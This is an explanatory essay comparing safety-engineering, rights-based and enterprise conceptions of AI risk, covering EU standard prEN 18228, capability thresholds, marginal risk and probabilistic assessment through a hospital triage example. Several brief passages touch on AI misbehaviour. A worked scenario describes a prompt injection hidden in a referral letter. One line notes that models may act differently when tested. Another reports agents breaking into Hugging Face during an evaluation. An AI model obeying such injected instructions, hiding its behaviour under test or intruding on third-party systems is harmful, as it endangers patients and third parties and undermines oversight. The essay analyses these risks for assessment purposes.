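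The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which no one may lawfully limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which may be limited under certain conditions. It also distinguishes rights that bind private companies as well as states from those that bind only states. A public and a private hospital could therefore have different legal duties when using identical software on similar patients, and the vendor could not discover this by testing the software.

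The categories are also hard to reconcile with residual risk. An engineer can reduce the chance of a wrong dose until the remaining risk is acceptable, but no amount of deliberate interference with an absolute right is acceptable. Interference with a qualified right is usually judged by whether it meets the law's conditions, which a low probability does not establish. JTC 21 evidently saw the difficulty, since an annex to the draft covers how protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with rights. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but contains no requirements.

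Monitoring is also difficult because makers of medical devices learn much from complaints and accident reports, and people cannot report an interference they don't know about. The woman with the stroke may never discover that software ranked her, and no single patient could see the difference between 4% and 14%. The vendor would have to look for such harm in data from many patients.

These doubts are stronger when someone has to decide what is acceptable than when an engineer is looking for causes, because biased training records lead to a wrong ranking in the same way whether the resulting harm is a stroke or discrimination. Specialists in rights also still use severity and likelihood. According to ETUC, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Denmark's human rights institute tell organisations to deliberate on both in a December 2025 guide to assessing AI's impact on rights. They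 also tell organisations to involve people who may be affected and to be publicly transparent throughout. The vendor could use the same hazard analysis and involve these people when it judges severity, which engineers have no particular training to do.

### The case for staying with international standards

Because of Europe's decision, a vendor that sells in several markets and already manages risk under ISO/IEC 23894 would have to produce a second assessment, with a different definition of risk, for its European customers. JTC 21 recognises the advantages of common standards. In its work plan, which ETUC published in 2024, it bases projects on international work wherever possible, to "minimize divergence and speed up delivery".

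The separate project has moved slowly. The iTeh listing gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, but the draft did not reach that stage until 7 May 2026. Agreement has been hard to reach on a companion draft on quality management, prEN 18286. ETUC reported that it failed its first enquiry in January 2026, both on the number of countries in favour and on their share of the population, and attracted 1,288 comments.

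A joint project would not necessarily have been faster. The JRC blamed much of the delay on difficulty agreeing on new projects and their scope, and a joint committee would have included countries with no reason to write EU fundamental rights into a standard. The companion draft also recovered quickly. CEN-CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

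The better argument for the international standards is that companies still need them for other purposes. The vendor has to assign responsibilities, train its staff and stay solvent, and prEN 18228 deliberately leaves out solvency. European standards bodies have not rejected the enterprise conception for such tasks. They had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894 when they asked members in early 2026 whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly. ETUC notes that ISO/IEC 42001 "is not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act". A certificate could therefore help the vendor win customers, but it would not give the vendor the legal presumption of conformity.

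### The timetable after the 2026 enquiry

National bodies consulted on prEN 18228 at different times. Finland's standards association, SFS (2026), took comments from 10 May to 9 July. The German consultation on DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) ran from 11 September to 11 November. No result of the European enquiry had appeared by early December. The iTeh listing, from the summer, gives a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027.

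CEN and CENELEC can now publish a standard after a successful enquiry without the formal vote that normally follows, leaving any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They describe this as exceptional and temporary. Companies would get the standard sooner, but a weakness that a national body spotted in 2026, such as the treatment of environmental damage, could remain in the first edition.

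Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed the Act's high-risk duties. These were due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products that already need independent checks. An amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*) and the second to August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to emergency triage.

The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to legal effect. If the risk standard appears in March 2027 and takes as long, it will be usable from early July, which leaves the vendor five months. If it fails its enquiry and needs the same five and a half months of revision as the companion draft, counting from the end of the German consultation, it could still take effect in late July. Either way, the vendor would have little time to test the assistant on minority-language patients. The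 hospital sees 200 time-critical patients a year, or only about 80 in five months, so the vendor would be wise to start collecting results before the standard is final.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how EU standards for AI are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The same source records that the Commission had earlier told a complainant that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes of JTC 21's meetings widely. Secrecy is harder to defend when a committee is deciding what counts as harm to a person's rights than when it is choosing a screw thread, because the people whose rights are at stake cannot see who argued for which wording.

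### Recording both kinds of loss

A company that uses both sets of standards needs a way to stop one kind of loss from hiding the other. The draft includes an annex on ISO 31000, which many of its readers will already use. Outside the standards bodies, Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis published AIRO in 2022, drawing on both ISO 31000 and the proposed AI Act. AIRO is an ontology, a vocabulary that defines concepts and the links between them in a form software can process. It separates a risk's consequences for objectives from its impacts on people.

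For a missed stroke, the hospital could record a $2 million claim as a consequence for its budget and the patient's brain damage as an impact on her health, and link both to the same wrong ranking. A manager could then search the records for every risk with a severe impact on patients, even those that barely affect the budget. If only one death in twenty leads to a claim, the other nineteen would still appear in the results.

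Such a vocabulary makes it easier to reuse evidence. The vendor could measure the assistant's miss rates once, then use them in both its European safety file and its own risk register. It could still draw different conclusions in each from the same 14% miss rate, because its business might be able to withstand a risk that the AI Act does not allow it to impose on patients.

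## Applying the three conceptions to general-purpose AI models

The triage assistant does one job, so its vendor knows roughly where to look for harm. Suppose the vendor rebuilds it on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer, and within a month the nurses are also using it to translate, check drug doses and write discharge letters. The developer's other customers use the same model to write software, design advertisements and draft wills. The model has no single intended use, which makes all three conceptions of risk harder to apply.

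A safety engineer who follows Guide 51 begins by listing a product's intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuses. For a general-purpose model, both lists are practically endless, because what the model can do depends partly on users' prompts and on the software that other companies connect to it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

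The harm-centred conception requires identifying the people who could suffer. The hospital can count the 200 patients a year who speak a minority language and need time-critical care, but the model's developer may not know that the hospital exists.

The enterprise conception seems easier to apply because the developer presumably knows its own objectives, although Ziosi and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model might lead to a breakthrough that changes them. For example, a company that set out to sell a writing aid might discover that its model can design drugs. It would then have objectives it had not considered when it set its risk criteria.

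Responsibility is also harder to assign. If the model misreads "heavy", the developer can say it never offered the model for triage, and the vendor can say the fault came with the model. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility between the companies involved.

They prefer Guide 51 to ISO 31000 because its guidance on protecting people is more specific, but it does not give the engineer an intended use to start from.

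### An operating envelope borrowed from cars

Khlaaf would solve the problem by requiring an operational design domain for each use, as makers of self-driving cars do. The domain would cover the area of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake.

Assessors choose an application and look for hazards by working through combinations of these headings. They rate each hazard, add safeguards and rate it again until they have dealt with all the undesirable risk. A company that offers a model for several applications must repeat the assessment for each one. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle.

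The method would have helped the hospital. Language is one of 19 protected characteristics on Khlaaf's list, so the assessors would have had a reason to test the assistant's accuracy by language before buying it. The list also has eight broad roles for people, such as end users and the subjects of a model's decisions. For one application, that makes

8 × 19 = 152

combinations of role and characteristic, many of which a hospital could quickly dismiss. Khlaaf's 17 areas of application would raise the number to 2,584, before anyone considered the parts of the system or the assets. Even that understates the work, because "human health" alone includes triage, therapy chatbots and drug design.

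A stated domain is also hard to enforce for a general-purpose model. A carmaker can program a car to hand control back to the driver when it snows. A model's developer can write terms of use and block some requests, but it often cannot tell whether a question about a weak arm comes from a nurse or a novelist. Someone who wants to misuse the model will ignore the stated domain.

The operational design domain therefore suits the hospital, which controls who uses the assistant and for what, much better than it suits the developer. The developer and its customers could divide the work, much as aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft. The developer could publish evidence about the model's general properties, such as its accuracy in each language, and each customer could assess its own use. This would not address the dangers that arise because almost anyone can use the model,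 which are the main focus of developers' own safety frameworks.

### Capability thresholds

Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to take a particular action, such as adding safeguards or delaying release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond that of the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development.

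Working this way has practical advantages. A developer can test what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas deaths and financial losses appear only afterwards. Waiting for enough biological attacks to estimate their frequency would be unacceptable. By setting a threshold, the company also commits to a response before it has a finished model ready to sell, when it has less to lose.

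But capability is only one component of risk, and Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model. Suppose an AI model raises the chance that an amateur's cyberattack succeeds from 1% to 2%. It would add one successful attack a year if amateurs make 100 attempts, and 1,000 if they make 100,000. The capability is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on it would trigger the same safeguards.

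Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds depart from established safety practice because they refer only to what a model can do. Aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for a given harm. Without such a figure, it is hard for a developer to say how strong the safeguards need to be. Capability thresholds are also a poor guide to harms, such as discrimination, that tests of the model alone do not reveal. The triage assistant could be equally capable in two hospitals but violate patients' rights in only one.

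Companies also use thresholds inconsistently. Some use a threshold to decide when to stop a release, while others set a series of thresholds, each requiring stricter security than the last. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out a safety margin, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. A margin matters because testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will, and so underestimate its capabilities.

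The companies' frameworks also mostly assess risks one at a time. They seldom explain how to combine the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, or whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Developers can therefore use capability thresholds to decide when to investigate further, but not to determine whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

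Many developers also estimate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. Like the French transport rule, this is sensible up to a point. If a dangerous recipe is already in every library, keeping a model from repeating it will prevent little harm.

The result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use very different ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Traditional safety assessments compare the risk, both before and after safeguards, with a fixed criterion. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline instead moves with each release, every model can look acceptable while the total risk rises.

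Suppose the hospital accepts any new version of its triage software that misses at most 5% more patients than the version before. The nurses alone missed 120 a year. If every version uses the full allowance, then after ten versions the hospital misses

120 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 195

patients a year. No single version was more than 5% worse than its predecessor. Against a fixed baseline of 120, the second version, with 132 misses, would already have failed.

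OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has the advantage of a fixed baseline. However, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. This is better than changing the requirements quietly, but one company's lower standard could still give the next company a reason to lower its own. A developer could guard against that by reporting the total risk alongside the marginal risk.

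### A probabilistic assessment, step by step

Estimating total risk requires probabilities and consequences. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies a method from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. New AI systems have no failure statistics, so assessors place each estimate in a broad band instead of calculating an exact figure. The rebuilt triage assistant can serve as an example, with invented probabilities.

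The assessors first choose an aspect of the system to examine. Aspects fall into four groups: capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act) and the areas of life where harm could occur. They then ask what could go wrong if this aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from both incompetence and competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants. At the hospital, the assessors choose the assistant's access to patients' records.

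They then write a scenario, working forwards from the aspect and backwards from the harm. Here, someone hides an instruction in a referral letter telling the model to rank every patient as routine. The model follows the instruction, and the staff do not notice for a week.

The assessors then rate severity on six levels. Level 1 begins at one death, level 2 at 20, level 3 at 700, level 4 at 40,000, level 5 at 3.5 million and level 6 at 500 million. A week with every time-critical patient in the ordinary queue would lead to about four extra deaths, so this scenario is at level 1.

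To estimate the likelihood, they give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody tries this within a year, a 30% chance that the model obeys and a 10% chance that the staff then miss the problem for a week. The probability of the whole scenario is

0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0015,

or about 1 in 670. That falls at level 6 on a likelihood scale from 0 to 8, where each step is mostly a factor of ten. The assessors look up severity level 1 and likelihood level 6 in a table, which gives a risk level of 3 out of a possible 9.

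The team records its evidence and assumptions throughout. If members disagree widely, they compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that still seems justified. A report card then shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects.

A general-purpose model can turn a local accident into a much larger one. For example, if 500 similar hospitals use the same model, a single attack could reach them all.

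| | One hospital | 500 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths | 4 | 2,000 |
| Severity level | 1 | 3 |
| Risk level, using the estimates above | 3 | 5 |
| Risk level if each of the three probabilities is a third as high | 1 | 3 |
| Risk level if each is three times as high | 4 | 6 |

The last two rows show how quickly uncertainty accumulates. Being wrong by a factor of three at each step changes the overall probability by a factor of 27, so it could be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 25. The method is still useful for comparing scenarios and finding the step where a safeguard would help most, but it is much less convincing as proof that a model meets a fixed limit.

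The language gap grows with the number of hospitals in the same way. The original assistant caused 1.6 more deaths a year among minority-language patients than the nurses did. At 500 hospitals, that would be 800 more deaths a year, and because they are almost certain to occur, the risk level would rise from 4 to 7. The scale does not count the 1,800 majority-language patients whose lives would be saved at the same hospitals.

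The report card shows only the highest level in each group, so a model with one scenario at level 5 looks the same as a model with fifty. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, but a busy executive might look only at the card.

### Where the numbers come from

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* identifies three main sources for the numbers in such assessments: tests, past incidents and expert judgement, all of which have serious weaknesses.

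Tests show whether a model has a capability, but not how often people will use it to do harm. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Incident records often leave out what the AI contributed, and estimates of the damage vary widely. Experts can fill the gaps, but consulting them properly takes time, they are prone to bias, and they struggle to give informed estimates without data from tests and incident records.

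In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray and colleagues set out a way to turn test results into probabilities. For each number in a scenario, they choose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts then estimate what the number would be if a model could complete each task, giving a best guess and a confidence interval. To reduce overconfidence, the experts discuss their answers before the researchers combine them.

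Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They first used threat reports, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, then estimated how much AI would add. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the full process for one scenario. To produce more estimates, the researchers experimented with replacing the experts with language models, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

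The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each number from its range of uncertainty, calculates the result and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible losses, which is more informative than one figure. But the spread can be too narrow if the simulation treats related numbers as independent. A scenario with ten numbers has 45 pairs that might be related, and according to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat every pair as independent.

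In the hospital's scenario, for example, the staff might usually have a 10% chance of missing a bad ranking for a week. But a model that obeys a hidden instruction might also write a persuasive reason for each ranking, which could raise that chance to 50%. The probability of the whole scenario would then be 0.0075, five times the earlier estimate, even though the chances of an attack and of the model obeying would be the same.

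Marginal risk will probably become harder to estimate. As attackers adopt AI, researchers will find fewer attacks carried out without it to use as a baseline. They may have to run experiments that give only some volunteers access to a model. Jackson and colleagues focus on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leave out bias, so their agenda would not cover the hospital's language gap.

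### Estimating risk while a system runs

An assessment can be out of date as soon as a developer updates the model. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that would estimate risk continually while an AI system is in use. They cite the definitions in ISO 31000 and the AI RMF, then define AI risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω),

where ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the amount of harm it would do and p(ω) is its probability. They divide this risk roughly among the system's data, hardware and model, and give each a risk budget.

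The program predicts how the AI system and its surroundings will interact, then compares the prediction with what happens. If they differ, it infers which component probably caused the difference and updates its estimates. It can then change how the system uses that component. The program also distinguishes fast changes, such as an unusually busy night, from slow ones, such as training data that no longer match the hospital's patients.

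Suppose the hospital allows eight expected deaths a year from missed cases: 4 from the data, 0.5 from the hardware and 3.5 from the model. The program estimates 5, 0.2 and 2.5 respectively, or 7.7 in total. The system meets the overall limit even though expected deaths from the data exceed their budget. The vendor could still see from the separate estimates that it should start with the data.

This is an advantage over a single test before release, but the program cannot observe the harm or its probability directly. People must supply the scale of harm and the budgets, which are the most disputed parts of the assessment. The program might also fail to detect a fault that was present from the start. If the assistant had always missed 14% of minority-language patients and nobody reported their later diagnoses to the program, it might detect no surprise.

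The division into data, hardware and model also leaves out human oversight, although Banerjee and Raju say users could add components. The hospital's rule that prevented nurses from overriding a ranking fits none of these three components. Because expected harm is an average, rare disasters can be hard to see in it, which is why Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole risk curve. Banerjee and Raju prove that their method keeps risk within budget under stated assumptions, so a hospital would have to check that they hold in its own wards.

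### What recent rules count as risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, although researchers have not agreed on a method. Jackson and colleagues summarise the law's definition of catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries towards the 50, and the harm must come from a single incident involving particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

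The law is harm-centred because the losses it counts fall mainly on people outside the company. It sets no maximum probability. The risk need only be "foreseeable and material", so developers have considerable freedom to decide when a remote danger matters.

The law's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than some others. An incident with 51 deaths would reach only the second of the six severity levels that Wisakanto and colleagues use. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A developer that considered only harm on that scale would overlook many events that count as catastrophic under California law. But the 800 extra deaths a year from the language gap at 500 hospitals would not count under SB 53, because they would occur one at a time and involve none of the listed conduct.

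The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the hazard-based conception. Developers who sign it agree to model how the most serious risks could lead to harm and to estimate those risks. They may express an estimate as anything from a word such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them, and experts have not agreed on what they are.

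The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 relies on the tools of enterprise risk management. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. The standards could direct the auditors to assess harm to the public, but if the standards cover only procedures, a company could pass its audit without showing how much risk its models pose.

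One recent event fits all three conceptions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A safety engineer would see a system in an unsafe state, while someone using the AI RMF would start with the harm to Hugging Face, a third party. OpenAI's managers would also see a legal risk to the company, because California sued it over the break-in in November, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported.
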